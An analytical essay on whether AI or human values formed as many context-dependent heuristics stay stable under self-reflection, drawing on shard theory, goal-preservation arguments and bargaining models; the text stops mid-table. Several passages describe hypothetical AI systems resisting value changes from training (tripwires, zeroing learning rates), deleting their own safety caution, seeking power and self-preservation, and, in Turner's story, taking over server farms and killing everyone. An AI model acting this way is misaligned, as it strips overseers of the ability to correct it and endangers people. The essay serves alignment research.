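# Whether Values Learned as Many Separate Heuristics Stay Stable Under Self-Reflection

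## Learned heuristics, values and what it means to survive reflection

In the theory of artificial intelligence, a motive is reflectively stable if a mind that examined it, and could remove it, would leave it in place. Theorists first developed the idea for imagined machines with one explicit goal. People do not seem to work that way, and AI systems that learn from reward may not either. A mind of this other kind may hold its values as many learned tendencies, each active only in some situations, and some in conflict with others. Would it keep those values once it could examine and change itself? The question matters for AI alignment, the attempt to build AI systems that pursue what people intend, because a system could acquire good values in training and later reason its way out of them. The question also applies to people, who sometimes talk themselves out of things they used to care about.

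### The pretzel case

A hypothetical woman wants pretzels only when a bag of them is within reach. She also cares about her health, and she does so in many situations, including at the supermarket, on the stairs, at the doctor's and in the kitchen where she keeps the pretzels. While at her desk, away from the pretzels, she asks herself which of the two motives she would rather keep.

The pretzel example comes from Alex Turner's *A shot at the diamond-alignment problem* (2022), a long thought experiment about training a robot to care about diamonds. Turner used it to show how someone can mispredict her own behavior. If she doesn't know that seeing the bag will make her want pretzels, she will wrongly predict that she'll walk past it and out the front door without eating any. This report adds the concern for health so that the desire for pretzels conflicts with another value.

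Her urge to eat is a heuristic, a learned tendency to favour certain actions in situations with certain features. Her health is a value, something a mind treats as worth pursuing across many situations. A heuristic can become a value if it comes to apply broadly enough. When the bag is open, the heuristic favours eating and the value favours walking on. This is an internal conflict, a state in which two of a mind's heuristics or values favour incompatible actions. She has no such conflict at her desk, because only one of the motives is active there. That evening she engages in self-reflection, which means she reasons about her own motives, including whether to keep or change them.

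Turner expects self-reflection to arise in a machine as a by-product of ordinary prediction. The system keeps learning to predict what it will observe, and because its own choices affect what it observes, it predicts better if it can model those choices. So it learns roughly which of its tendencies led to which decisions, and how an upcoming situation will activate them. Later it learns how further training will change those tendencies, and it can then start to influence those changes.

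### How reinforcement could turn a reaction into a value

Shard theory offers one account of where a want like this would come from. Turner and Quintin Pope, then a doctoral student at Oregon State University, put it forward in 2022. A shard is a heuristic or group of heuristics, formed by reinforcement, that influences decisions in some contexts. *The Shard Theory of Human Values*, a summary by the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI, 2022), gives the example of a friend's smile. The smile activates a person's reward centre, and the brain then strengthens the thoughts that led up to it, such as deciding to visit or tell a joke. The result is a "friendship-shard", which inclines the person to spend time with the friend when the friend is nearby.

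David Udell's *Shard Theory: An Overview* (2022) traces how a heuristic forms, starting at birth. A baby begins with reward circuitry fixed by its genes and a cortex whose computations are random, so apart from some reflexes its movements are random too. When a lollipop eventually lands on its tongue, the sugar triggers the reward circuitry. This circuitry is too crude to identify what caused the success, but Udell suggests that it might plausibly strengthen whatever the brain was doing over the last thirty seconds that it was not doing just before. That includes the activity of a circuit that happened to respond to a bright red disc in the centre of the visual field by reaching for it, so the baby becomes more likely to reach for red discs. The accidental reaction has become a very simple heuristic, which involves no plan and no concept of a lollipop.

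Heuristics then link up. Suppose that crying brings an adult who is holding a lollipop. When the disc comes into view, the baby reaches for it and tastes sugar, and the same rule strengthens both the crying and the reaching. The rule also strengthens any twitch that occurred at the right moment, but twitches do not regularly lead to sugar, so later rewards give them no steady support and they persist at most as tics. Anything the baby can represent that does help a little keeps gaining strength. Udell infers that a simple learner ends up with many partial stand-ins for whatever earned the reward, rather than a single goal.

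To become a value, a heuristic has to operate when its original cue is absent, which requires a model of the world. Turner's robot starts with a heuristic like "if a diamond is nearby, approach it". Its trainers then put diamonds at the end of mazes and present them after it wins games of chess. Reward strengthens the diamond heuristic in every task because a diamond is always present, but it strengthens a maze-solving trick only in mazes. Meanwhile, the robot learns to plan by imagining a course of action, predicting the consequences and adjusting. Once the diamond heuristic can influence planning by favouring plans whose predicted outcome contains diamonds, it no longer needs a diamond in view and affects most of what the robot does. On the same account, the desire for pretzels stopped developing early because the reward only came with the bag in sight, while a concern for health would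 have drawn on rewards in many different settings.

Pope uses "value" more narrowly. In a 2023 interview on AXRP, a podcast about AI safety research, he said that human values lie partly in which plans occur to people and partly in how they compare those plans. People asked how to get someone's mother out of a burning building think of a fire crew, not of an explosion that throws her body clear. The host, Daniel Filan, objected that much of what shapes a person's plans is habit or ease and has little to do with values. Pope answered that values are mostly the tendencies that people endorse in themselves and that others endorse in them. For example, a person wants to remain good but doesn't much care about remaining better at Python than at JavaScript, and would accept a pill that changed this by improving her JavaScript.

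Counting only endorsed motives as values is a reasonable account of how people use the word, but it comes close to settling the question about reflection by definition. Any motive that fails examination was then never a value, so values always survive. Breadth across situations is a better criterion here because it leaves open whether the mind would endorse its own values.

Shard theory's proponents have acknowledged that it is one hypothesis about how values form. Udell thought it would probably not pan out, partly because it fails to explain how adults get better at learning from their mistakes, sometimes long after the event and with no reward or punishment at the time. Greater wisdom should not change the crude circuitry that assigns credit. ErisApprentice (2024), in *Shard Theory - is it true for humans?*, compared the theory with psychological and neuroscientific work on learning. The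 theory's emphasis on context resembles conditioning, but it leaves out top-down influences, which may make value learning in the brain less local than the theory implies.

A commenter on Turner's post raised a separate doubt about artificial networks. The diamond story assumes that training elaborates the heuristics that already work. But each training step strengthens every connection that would have contributed to the desired result, and in a very large network this may strengthen all the relevant heuristics together. Turner's first open question is whether the whole picture is sound, which researchers would have to answer by looking inside trained networks. Whatever they find, the problem of reflection arises for any mind with many learned motives that are tied to context. The pretzel case is ordinary enough to make it believable that people, at least, have such motives.

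### One utility function, or many heuristics

In the reference entry *Reflective stability*, AI alignment theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky calls an agent reflectively stable in some regard if, when it can construct a successor or modify its own code, it will only construct a successor that thinks similarly in that regard. An agent that accepts any plan whose expected score is good enough does not have a reflectively stable design. It would approve of building another agent like itself, but it might also approve of building one that pursues the highest score possible, since that result would be good enough too. *Evaluating Stability of Unreflective Alignment* (Lucassen, Henry and colleagues, 2024) defines a reflectively stable property more simply, as one that an AI preserves when it has the choice to modify itself. Applied to minds in general, a value or mechanism is reflectively stable if a mind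 that had examined it, and could remove or replace it, would keep it.

If an agent has a single utility function, it is usually easy to tell whether its values would survive reflection. A utility function assigns a number to every outcome, and the agent picks the action with the highest expected number. *Reflectively consistent degree of freedom* (Yudkowsky, 2016) uses Gandhi as an example. Gandhi does not want to kill people, so he would refuse a pill that made him want to, because he can foresee what he would do after taking it.

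The reasoning generalizes. Suppose an agent has utility function U and considers replacing it with V, its abilities staying the same. With V in place it would choose the action that scores best by V; call this a(V). If it keeps U it will choose a(U). But the agent decides about the replacement now, while it still has U, and a(U) is by definition the available action with the highest expected U. So

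E[U(a(U))] ≥ E[U(a(V))]

and the replacement can gain nothing by the standard that the agent uses to judge it. There are exceptions, for instance when somebody offers a paperclip maximizer a great many paperclips in return for changing its goal, which is why Yudkowsky adds "ceteris paribus". Acting to keep one's goals for this reason goes by the name of goal preservation. Nothing in the argument depends on what U contains. It works for paperclips as well as it does for Gandhi.

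Suppose the pretzel eater is offered a pill that would permanently remove her desire for pretzels. To make the same argument, we need to know what standard she uses to judge the pill, and she has no single standard. At her desk, her concern for health is active and her desire for pretzels is not, so she takes the pill. In the kitchen, with her hand in the bag, she may well put it off until tomorrow. It isn't obvious which of these choices should count as the one based on *her values*.

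If she takes the pill, whether she has kept her values depends on what counts as her values. If they are the things she pursues across many situations, she has kept them. If they include everything that used to move her, she has lost one. If they are the balance among her motives, they have changed a little. It is also unclear whether this is value drift, a change in a mind's values over time that its earlier values would not have endorsed, because one of her earlier motives favoured the pill and another did not.

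*Value drift threat models* (2023) describes how a mind could lose values unintentionally, because the motives active when it makes decisions about itself may differ from those active in everyday life. People care about fun, but those who write moral philosophy, and have to justify each step to others, often end up with an ideal that has little fun in it. An AI that designs its successor in a comparable frame of mind could leave out whatever motives were inactive at the time. The post adds that the influence of motives may follow a power law, with a few strong motives and a long tail of weak ones, such as an impulse to eat cake. The strong ones would then drive the redesign, and most of the weak ones would disappear. A reader called Justis replied that some momentous decisions are easy, since one can decline to destroy the world without consulting every value one has. The post answers that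 this refusal is easy because it keeps other options open, and that a permanent commitment, which requires someone to specify what counts as a human being, would be much harder. Both sides argue from examples, and the power law is a guess. The point about active motives doesn't depend on that guess, since the moral philosophy example already illustrates it.

Udell thinks the two kinds of mind differ in degree. A complete utility function over possible worlds is far too big for a brain to represent, and shards are roughly what remains after the brain compresses it into a few terms. If the shards negotiated perfectly, the mind would behave much like a maximizer of some blend of their values. Turner thinks a reflective mind would reach this state through an agreement among its shards, which he calls a values handshake. Coherence arguments, which concern how inconsistent preferences leave an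 agent worse off, support a similar conclusion. Until the shards reach such an agreement, the question of whether the mind would keep its values has no single answer, because the mind has no single standard for judging it.

### Four things that "stable" can mean

Some of the ambiguity goes away once one specifies what has to stay the same.

| What stays the same | In the pretzel case | How one could check |
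|---|---|---|
| Stated ranking | She still says that health matters more to her than pretzels | Ask her before and after she reflects |
| Behaviour | She acts as she did before when the bag is open | Watch her in the kitchen |
| Endorsement | Having examined a motive, she would keep it even if she could drop it | Offer her the pill once she has thought it over |
| Carry-over | Her concern for health guides her in unfamiliar situations, and is recognizably the same concern | Put her in a situation she has never met |

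Reflective stability in Yudkowsky's sense means that an agent continues to endorse its values and has the power to act on that endorsement. The other three can each occur without it and without one another.

After her evening of thought, she might still rank health above pretzels but now throw the bag out, so her behaviour has changed even though her stated ranking is the same. Or she might announce that health is overrated and go on eating exactly as much as before. She might also keep saying that health comes first and keep eating the pretzels, in which case her stated ranking and her behaviour are both stable but contradict each other.

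Steady behaviour can depend on a person's surroundings. Udell describes someone who alternates between binge drinking and carefully avoiding the bar. In shard theory's terms, a coalition of shards keeps him away from cues that would activate the drinking shard, which takes over once he meets one. Months of sobriety would look like a change of motive even if he had only changed his route home. The same may be true of the woman who stops buying pretzels.

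Behaviour can persist only because nobody has examined the reasons for it. Imagine someone who eats a few pretzels every afternoon without ever thinking about it, and who would stop as soon as she did. Lucassen and colleagues argue that an AI's good conduct could rest on this kind of inattention, and that better planning would end it. They picture an agent's plans as a stack, with its broadest aims at the top and its immediate task at the bottom. A good planner has to know when to step back from a task and reconsider something higher up. They propose that it should ideally do so whenever replanning from some level, with everything it now knows, would change its immediate priority. An agent that followed this rule exactly would reconsider any high-level aim that it would abandon on inspection, including the one that had kept it aligned. In their preliminary tests, on models no later than GPT-4o,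 larger and more capable models tended to step back more and have less stable preferences. Those models are now several generations old, so the results are dated, but the argument does not depend on them.

In the opposite case, she doesn't endorse the desire but keeps acting on it. She examines it, disowns it, finds that no pill exists to remove it, and eats from the bag again the next day. She can also endorse a motive that she ranks low. She might conclude that she likes being someone who can't pass an open bag, and refuse the pill, while still saying that her health comes first whenever anyone asks. The desire is then reflectively stable, even though she would rank it below her health in any direct comparison.

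Carry-over is the hardest of the four to check in advance. Her concern for health took shape when it meant less salt, fewer snacks and more exercise. Then she takes up long-distance running in hot weather, loses salt in her sweat, and a friend offers her a bag of pretzels during a run. Her value could carry over as "avoid salty snacks" or as "keep the body working". Both fit every choice she has made so far, but they lead to different choices about the pretzels. Her stated ranking and her conduct in the kitchen don't show which way her value will carry over. Her endorsement may not either, if she never asked herself which of the two she was endorsing.

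Udell argues that, in general, a common rule for several shards has to satisfy each shard within the contexts that shard covers, but what the rule implies elsewhere is "completely undetermined". He compares the process to testing moral theories against one's intuitions, since people also lack intuitions about strange enough cases. A commenter on *Value drift threat models* observed that a rapid and permanent change of environment is enough to make a mind's values drift like this, without anyone editing the mind. One of Turner's open questions concerns a case where the environment stays the same and only the mind's picture of itself changes. A robot that believed it was a body, and learned to like being near diamonds, discovers that it is a program running across a server farm. Turner asks whether the old motive would still become active. The robot's training also doesn't determine what being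 near a diamond would now mean.

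## The view that heuristics protect themselves and bargain

A mind with no single standard for judging its motives could still keep them if each motive gave it a reason to preserve that motive. Turner's diamond story relies on this idea. A robot that cares about diamonds predicts that it will end up with fewer of them if it stops caring, so it avoids whatever would make it stop. The same reasoning applies to anything else it cares about. When two of its concerns conflict, it looks for a policy that serves both better than further conflict would. The self-protection argument comes from older work on machines with a single goal, and it needs extra assumptions when there are many goals.

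### The argument for a single goal

Steve Omohundro argued in the conference paper *The Basic AI Drives* (2007, published 2008) that almost any sufficiently advanced AI system would protect its goals from modification unless its designers took steps to prevent this. In a talk on the paper, *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), he explained that a change to a system's own software affects everything it does afterwards. A change that makes the system learn faster benefits it for as long as it runs, but one that slightly alters its goals may make it behave badly, by its current goals, for just as long. His example is an agent that loves books and acquires the goal of burning them. An agent that can foresee such results will study itself closely before changing itself.

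For a mind that is moved by some concern X, the argument runs as follows.

1. The mind favours plans that it predicts will lead to more X.
2. It predicts that a certain plan would weaken its concern for X.
3. It predicts that, with a weaker concern, it would do less to bring X about, so there would be less X.
4. It judges the plan by the concern for X that it has now.
5. It is able to reject the plan, and nothing else that moves it outweighs X.

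So it rejects the plan.

The mind needs a model of its own motives to predict that its concern for X would weaken. The pretzel eater lacks one if she doesn't know what the sight of the bag does to her. The mind also needs to look beyond the change itself, because if it plans only for the next minute, it may lose nothing in that minute by giving up a goal. It must also be able to block the change. An AI system might foresee exactly what retraining will do to it and have no way to stop its developers. Finally, the concern for X has to be active when the mind makes the choice. A machine with one explicit utility function always meets this condition, since it consults the function for every decision, but the pretzel eater's desire for pretzels is often inactive when she makes a choice.

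The formal results depend on judging the plan by one's present concern. Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, modelled an agent that at each step chooses both an action in the world and the utility function it will use next. They concluded that the ability to self-modify is harmless if and only if the agent anticipates the consequences of its modifications and evaluates the future with its current utility function. In one of their examples, an agent rewarded for playing chess finds a bug in the text interface it uses to submit moves. By typing a command instead of a move, it can give itself a utility function that always returns the maximum score.

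Let V₀ be the agent's present way of scoring a situation, V_t the one it will have at time t, and s_t the situation at that time. An agent that maximizes

E[Σ V₀(s_t)]

has no use for the command, because it would win fewer games and its present function counts games. An agent that maximizes

E[Σ V_t(s_t)]

will type the command at once, since afterwards every situation gets full marks.

Hibbard's *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) proved that an agent will not change its utility function if it modifies itself only for a strict gain by its current utility function. If a change would leave the score the same, the agent does not make it. Hibbard's result showed that at least one optimal policy involves no self-modification. Everitt and colleagues later strengthened it by showing that every optimal policy is essentially of this kind.

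Philosophers disagree about whether rationality requires an agent to keep its goals. Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, argue that it does not. In one of their examples, Ronya's goal is to eat cake when someone presents it to her. She abandons the goal on Monday night and declines a slice on Tuesday. She passed up no cake while she had the goal, so she never failed to pursue a goal she had. In a discussion of the paper on the forum LessWrong, a critic replied with a version of another case. Marian wants to paint a wall blue, which takes two days, and she will lose this goal after the first day unless she presses a button to preserve it. The critic argued that if she doesn't press the button, she is irrational at that moment, because she still wants a blue wall and is neglecting a necessary means of getting one.

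The critic seems right about Marian, whose goal concerns how the wall ends up. Ronya's goal, "eat cake when it appears", may mean that she wants to decline as few slices as possible. In that case, she can foresee Tuesday's refusal on Monday, which gives her a reason to keep the goal. But the goal may only describe how she reacts to cake, in which case it doesn't affect what she does on Monday night. Many heuristics are like this when they first form. For example, the baby that reaches for red discs isn't trying to make itself reach more in the future. A heuristic can give a mind a reason to protect that heuristic only once it influences planning, as the robot's diamond heuristic eventually does.

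Designers might also remove the incentive to preserve goals. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) describes goals for which the possibility of an update never changes which actions are best for the agent. Whether an agent preserves its goals therefore depends on how it values futures in which they have changed, and doesn't follow merely from having goals.

### From one goal to many

In his talk, Omohundro considered machines with more than one goal, such as a chess robot that people also want to play checkers. He proposed a utility function that weighs one game against the other, and the argument then applies to that function. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) objects that arguments of this type tend to treat an intelligent agent as a unitary optimizer, with one overriding goal that determines all its lesser ones. Evolved agents such as humans do not have a single utility function.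 Evolution favoured whatever helped their ancestors survive and reproduce, but it did so by giving them an immense variety of partial guides to behaviour.

The argument needs a stronger premise when an agent has many goals instead of one. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) makes this point about self-preservation. Staying in existence has to help the agent achieve its goals as a set, not just help with a wide range of single goals. That is plausible for self-preservation, since someone who wants both health and pretzels has to be alive to enjoy either. It is less plausible for goal preservation. If she keeps her desire for pretzels, she gets more pretzels but worse health, so she may achieve more of what she wants overall by dropping one of her goals.

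Turner's version applies the argument to each motive separately. The diamond shard makes the robot less likely to adopt a plan that the robot expects to weaken its concern for diamonds, and a shard for playing games does the same for games. All the shards rely on the robot's single planner and world model for these predictions. Each active shard raises or lowers the chance that the robot adopts a plan, which shard theory calls "bidding" for or against the plan.

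Turner also gives a reason to think that shards judge by present standards. Someone who values time with friends could search for a plan that her future self would rate as the best possible time with them. She can predict that the search would lead her to daydream about her friends instead of seeing them, which is not what she values now, so she never starts it.

In this version, a mind has a separate reason to keep each of its motives, and the strength of each reason depends on how strong that motive is when the mind chooses. This is why the pretzel eater's answer about the pill depended on where she was.

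### How the robot keeps its concern for diamonds

Turner wrote the diamond story to see whether simple training methods could give an AI a lasting concern for something. He chose diamonds because they are simpler than human values. He expected many of the details he invented to be wrong.

The robot first learns about the world by predicting large amounts of data, and learns to move by imitating people, some of whom walk towards diamonds. Its trainers then reward it for approaching a diamond and penalize it for approaching substitutes such as a sapphire, five chairs or a white shiny object. They do this before the robot knows anything about its training, so it cannot fake its reactions. Later they offer it a choice between two certain diamonds and an even chance of five, penalizing the first option and rewarding the second. The gamble is worth 2.5 diamonds on average, so the robot learns to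 seek more diamonds instead of stopping once it has enough. Other shards also form. Seeking power helps with many tasks, so training strengthens a tendency to seek it for its own sake, and the robot also acquires weak concerns for reward and for human approval.

Once the robot begins to model its own motives, its shards tend to favour more self-knowledge, because predicting its own behaviour helps it get more diamonds, gain more power and win more games. It reads about value drift and records its own internal activity.

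At this stage the goal-preservation argument applies, and the robot faces its own alignment problem. It wants to keep getting smarter, but the training that achieves this could also make it care less about diamonds. The successors it builds may not care about diamonds either. A new environment may activate its shards in different proportions, so that the power-seeking shard takes over from the diamond shard that governed it during training. Turner also allows for an "internal coup", in which some shards suddenly push for a self-modification that shifts the balance among them.

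The robot may set tripwires that restore an earlier copy of itself if its values start to shift. It may also limit how strongly any shard can activate, and cancel a harmful training step by briefly setting its learning rate to zero. It can test an update on a sandboxed copy first. Turner thinks a machine is better placed to do this than a person, because it can read and edit its own weights, keep backups and run experiments on copies. In the story, the robot also takes over the world's server farms and kills everyone. Turner accepts this within the story because the exercise is only about whether the robot ends up making diamonds.

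These precautions work best if the robot takes them before its values drift. As a last resort, Turner suggests, the robot could realize that a past update changed its values and reverse the update, "if that's still motivationally possible". The qualification matters because a robot that cares less about diamonds than it used to has less reason to restore its old concern, and none if it has stopped caring. The story therefore requires the diamond shard to dominate before the robot can manage its own values, and to keep dominating until it can.

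In the last stage, the values handshake, the shards agree on one policy. By then the robot has separate shards for acquiring, seeing and producing diamonds. The first is active in most situations, the second mainly when diamonds are nearby, and the third when the robot has the materials and technology. It also has shards for power, reward, games and approval. In Turner's account, the robot combines all of these into a single utility function that is reflectively stable and applies everywhere.

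In a note dated 16 December 2022, Turner added that the story is not meant to produce a diamond maximizer. He thinks it would be extremely hard, and "anti-natural", to get an agent that, after reflecting, optimizes one simple quantity such as diamonds. His view is compatible with the handshake, because a single utility function can contain terms for diamonds, power, games and much else. The handshake has to settle how much each term counts. Nate Soares, an alignment researcher whose criticism of the story Turner answered, thinks this depends heavily on how a mind resolves its conflicts.

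### A hundred distant diamonds

Turner illustrates the handshake with a robot that has some diamonds nearby and a limited time to collect 100 more from far away. The nearby diamonds activate the shard for seeing diamonds, so the robot goes to look at them and misses the chance to collect the others. It would do better to collect the distant diamonds first.

| Policy | Extra diamonds | Sees the nearby diamonds? |
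|---|---|---|
| Look first | 0 | Yes |
| Collect first, look afterwards | 100 | Yes, but later |

Collecting first is a Pareto improvement, a change that leaves at least one party better off and none worse off. The robot can adopt it whichever shard is stronger, and without deciding how much seeing diamonds matters compared with owning them.

The example works because the robot can put off looking at diamonds. Turner lists the number of seconds spent seeing diamonds among the quantities that the robot's shards care about. If the trip takes an hour, the robot loses an hour of looking, so the policy is a Pareto improvement only if the robot makes up the time later, perhaps by looking at its 100 new diamonds. If a thief were about to take the nearby diamonds, the robot would have to choose between looking at them and making the trip. The pretzel eater usually has to choose too, because the pretzels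 are just as salty if she goes for a run before eating them.

### Dividing ten hours

When no policy fully satisfies both concerns, any agreement has to be a compromise. The Nash bargaining solution is a standard rule in game theory for choosing one. Each party has a fallback, which is what it gets without an agreement, and the solution is the compromise that maximizes the product of the parties' gains over their fallbacks.

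As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose the robot has ten hours a day to divide between making diamonds and looking at them, and every hour counts equally for the concern it serves. Without an agreement, the robot keeps switching between the two and wastes half the day. In a workshop, where materials and tools keep its heuristic for making diamonds strongly active, it ends up with four hours of making and one of looking. These are the fallbacks. If the agreement gives x hours to making, it leaves 10 − x for looking, and the product of the gains is

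(x − 4)((10 − x) − 1) = (x − 4)(9 − x)

The two factors always add up to 5, so their product is largest, at 6.25, when each is 2.5. Making then gets 6.5 hours and looking gets 3.5. An equal split of five hours each would give gains of 1 and 4, for a product of only 4.

If the same robot is in a vault full of diamonds, where the heuristic for looking is stronger, the fallbacks become one hour of making and four of looking, and the solution becomes 3.5 hours of making and 6.5 of looking. The robot has learned nothing new about diamonds and has had no further training. But if it makes a permanent agreement in the vault, it will spend three fewer hours a day making diamonds than if it had made the agreement in the workshop, even after it returns to the workshop.

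So an agreement preserves values roughly in proportion to their strength when it is made. If the fallbacks are 4 and 1 and the total is 10, a proportional split would be 8 and 2. Nash's rule instead divides the gains from agreement equally, which gives 6.5 and 3.5 and leaves the weaker concern better off.

The weaker concern gets this protection only if it has a fallback. Suppose the robot settles its policy in an empty room, where the heuristic for looking is inactive. If it can't alter its heuristics, it does better to set some time aside for looking, because if it schedules ten hours of making, the next diamond it sees will restart the old conflict and leave it with four hours of making and one of looking. But if the robot can delete the heuristic for looking, the conflict never returns, and it spends all ten hours making and none looking.

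The goal-preservation argument assumes that a mind has power over its own motives, since it needs that power to protect them. The same power lets it delete a motive it would otherwise have to accommodate. The pretzel eater might sensibly allow herself pretzels on Fridays if she had no pill to remove the craving, but if she has one, she can take it at her desk and skip the compromise. If each heuristic could veto changes, any change would have to accommodate the inactive ones too. Turner describes no such veto. His handshake takes place among the shards active at the time and favours what matters to the most powerful and reflective of them.

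Bargaining also gives a mind reasons to change its motives. Under Nash's rule, each extra hour of fallback adds half an hour to a concern's share of the final split, so a robot strongly moved by one concern has a reason to strengthen it before settling on a policy. Omohundro described a similar exception to goal preservation, which he credited to Carl Shulman. An agent in a conflict may benefit from adding a desire for costly retribution to its utility function and letting its opponents see it, because the threat deters them. Similarly, if the robot made one of its concerns more stubborn to get better terms, it would protect that concern but also change it.

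The agreement is risky for each shard, because in Turner's story one utility function replaces the shards, and each survives only as a term in that function. Omohundro's later paper *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013) notes that a system with many copies will usually still want to preserve itself, because it is more certain of its own commitment to its utility function than of the copies'. By the same logic, a robot that is strongly moved to look at diamonds has some reason to keep the original heuristic in case the new function serves it badly.

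### Why self-protection does not keep the mixture stable

Thomas Larsen, who writes about AI safety, rejected the shard account of reflective stability in a short post on LessWrong. Much like the pretzel eater, he habitually eats sugary food when it is in front of him. He does not endorse the habit and would try to leave it out if he were designing himself from scratch. He expects that an AI designing its successors would likewise leave out many of the patterns that made it look nice in training.

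A commenter replied that people tend to dislike heuristics like the one for sugar because they are rarely rewarded, have little power and get in the way of stronger ones, and that people do not generally come to dislike altruism. Larsen answered that an AI may look nice only because many shards balance one another, so losing some could upset the balance even if nobody can predict which will go. He also expected the shards that plan ahead, seek power and favour their own preservation to become more dominant, and thought these were probably less nice. He had little confidence in either point because he considered both too vague.

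An example with invented numbers makes the point about balance more precise. The robot is deciding whether to run its diamond-making furnace past the safe limit while people are working nearby. Its concern for making diamonds favours the plan with a strength of 5. Its concern for the people and its caution, which is active only when a hazard is in view, each oppose the plan with a strength of 3. The total is 5 − 3 − 3 = −1, so the robot rejects the plan.

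Later, the robot is revising its own code in an office and considers deleting its caution. It correctly predicts that it would then run the furnace past its limit, so its concern for diamonds adds 5 in favour of the deletion and its concern for people subtracts 3. Its caution contributes nothing because the office has no hazard. The total is 5 − 3 = 2, so the robot deletes its caution. When it faces the furnace again the next day, the total is again 2, and it runs the furnace past the limit.

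Each of the three concerns, whenever it was active, would have inclined the robot against deleting it. The robot also predicted the consequences correctly. Its mixture of values changed anyway, and it now does something it used to refuse to do.

This could not have happened if the three concerns had kept the same strengths in every situation. They would have added up to a single utility function, and the results about single goals would have applied to it. The robot would have scored the deletion at −1, as it scored the furnace plan, and rejected it. A mind with several motives can be unstable in this way only if their strengths vary between situations, as they do in any mind made of context-dependent heuristics.

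A robot that understood this could, for instance, refuse as a precaution to edit itself until it had pictured the situations in which each of its motives matters. But some motive would have to be active in the office to make it adopt this rule. One of Turner's open questions is how to connect the diamond shard to the robot's model of itself so that other shards cannot remove it. He finds this question harder than the ones about early training, and thinks a more confident answer will probably require a better theory of how values form.

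Rarely used motives could also be deleted. Omohundro allowed that a system might delete parts of its utility function if they took up a lot of storage and it did not expect to use them, though he thought this was probably not very likely. It seems more likely in a mind with thousands of heuristics, many of them rarely active, and the robot's caution would be an obvious candidate for deletion. The commenter's example of altruism may be safer, because concern for other people can be active almost anywhere. But if an AI had learned to be considerate only when someone in front of it was asking for help, that concern, like the robot's caution, could be inactive when the AI revised itself.

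## The view that the outcome depends on how conflicts are resolved

The robot lost its caution because that motive was inactive in the office where it revised its code. It could avoid this mistake by bringing all its motives to mind before changing anything, but it would still have to settle the conflicts among them. Nate Soares argues that the result is very sensitive to how it does so. If he is right, a robot that cares strongly about diamonds now may not care about them after reflecting.

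### What training leaves behind

Soares begins his criticism of Turner's diamond story with training, arguing that a robot rewarded only for things to do with diamonds never really learns to think. If the trainers also set it problems that demand thought, he argues, the rewards strengthen other motives, such as wanting to understand the world or to use its memory efficiently. The robot may also learn values close to the intended one, such as a liking for glittering things, stones cut in a certain style, or being close to diamonds whether or not more of them exist.

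Turner accepts much of this, and his own story includes several by-products. He asked why the near misses would replace a concern for diamonds rather than exist alongside it, and he saw no harm in an agent that also values understanding the world. He considered the diamond shard failing to form properly one of the main ways the story could go wrong, but thought fairly simple measures might prevent it. So both expect the robot to start reflecting with many motives, only some of which concern diamonds. Soares objects that Turner's account of reflection shows only that the robot will notice this, and gives no reason why it should settle on diamonds.

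### Distance and mockery

Soares supports his claim with two examples about people. In the first, someone cares about others enough that they probably couldn't kill a hundred thousand people one by one, but they could drop a nuclear bomb. A person who notices this inconsistency in themselves can resolve it by deciding to care about people who are out of sight as much as people in front of them, or by deciding that people in front of them deserve no more concern than people described abstractly.

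The second example is someone who really enjoys mocking a group they dislike but feels slightly uneasy about it. In *Niceness is unnatural* (2022), Soares imagines that the unease eventually leads the person to reform and to flinch from being snide. He concludes that the enjoyment being stronger is not much evidence that it will prevail as the person gets better at reflecting.

These examples raise different problems. The person who enjoys mockery has two opposed motives, and the weaker one wins. The person who could drop the bomb has one concern and has to decide how far it extends. Measuring its strength wouldn't help, because someone can care very strongly about people nearby and still decide either way.

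Soares gives similar examples for machines. An AI might notice that it is nice only when a smiling person is in front of its camera, and resolve the inconsistency by discarding niceness. Or it might be kind when it thinks about particular people and ruthless when it thinks about game theory in the abstract, and conclude that the game theory is right. He grants that each story is implausible on its own, but claims more generally that a small change in how a mind reflects can produce a large change in what it does.

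A commenter on Soares's criticism thought that the human examples prove little. They argued that people care about others inconsistently because evolution never selected for caring about others as such, and at most favoured looking trustworthy to likely allies. Evolution selected far more strongly for raising children, they said, and intelligent people do not generally decide to get rid of theirs. Another reader answered that people with more education and income tend to have fewer children, and that some people conclude on philosophical grounds that nobody should have any. The commenter replied that plenty of people with access to education and contraception still want large families. Birth rates depend on money, work and much else besides reflection, so they are poor evidence for either side. The exchange does show that Soares's argument assumes an AI's good motives would be as patchy as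 human concern for strangers. Training that rewarded concern for people in many different settings might make those motives less patchy.

In *Reflection and Self-Modification Make It All Harder*, one of the online resources for their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares give a reason why two minds with the same motive might treat it differently. People tend to be fond of their curiosity. An AI could have the same impulse without the fondness, and might replace it with an explicit calculation of what new information is worth. They also report knowing several people who trace their adult outlook to a particular thought on a particular day when they were five, six or seven, and who doubt that the thought would have come to them later if they had missed it. These reports are weak evidence, since nobody can observe the life they would have had otherwise.

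*Won't AIs fix their own flaws as they get smarter?*, from the same resources, argues that a mind corrects whatever it currently counts as a flaw. Wiser people may tend to resolve a conflict between spite and harmony in favour of harmony, but they do so using other human motives, whereas an AI would use whatever drives it had. Turner agrees that a mind judges changes to itself by its present motives, but infers that good values would last. Yudkowsky and Soares expect alien values to last and humane ones to be fragile. Both expectations can hold only if humane results are rare among the possible ones, so that a mind could easily move away from them but would seldom arrive at them. Their argument therefore needs a claim about which outcomes are common, as well as the claim that reflection is sensitive.

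### Three commitments that cannot all be kept

The method of resolving a conflict can matter even when a person has all the relevant motives in mind and knows how strong each one is. For example, a person might believe, with invented weights, that she should help those who suffer (0.9), that distance does not matter (0.5), and that she need not give up most of what she has (0.6). Any two of these commitments are compatible, but the three together conflict because so many people suffer far away that helping them as she would help a neighbour would take most of what she has.

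Suppose she always resolves a conflict by dropping the commitment with the lowest weight. If she does so at once, she drops the second commitment, which has a weight of 0.5. She still helps people, but because distance now matters to her, she helps mainly those nearby and keeps most of her money.

Suppose that before dropping anything she spends an evening thinking about the first two commitments together. They support each other. If suffering is the reason to help, where it happens seems irrelevant, and picturing a distant stranger's pain makes the duty to help feel more pressing. Let the weight of each commitment rise by 0.2 as a result, up to a maximum of 1.

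| Commitment | Starting weight | After she considers the first two together |
|---|---|---|
| Help those who suffer | 0.9 | 0.9 + 0.2 = 1.1, capped at 1 |
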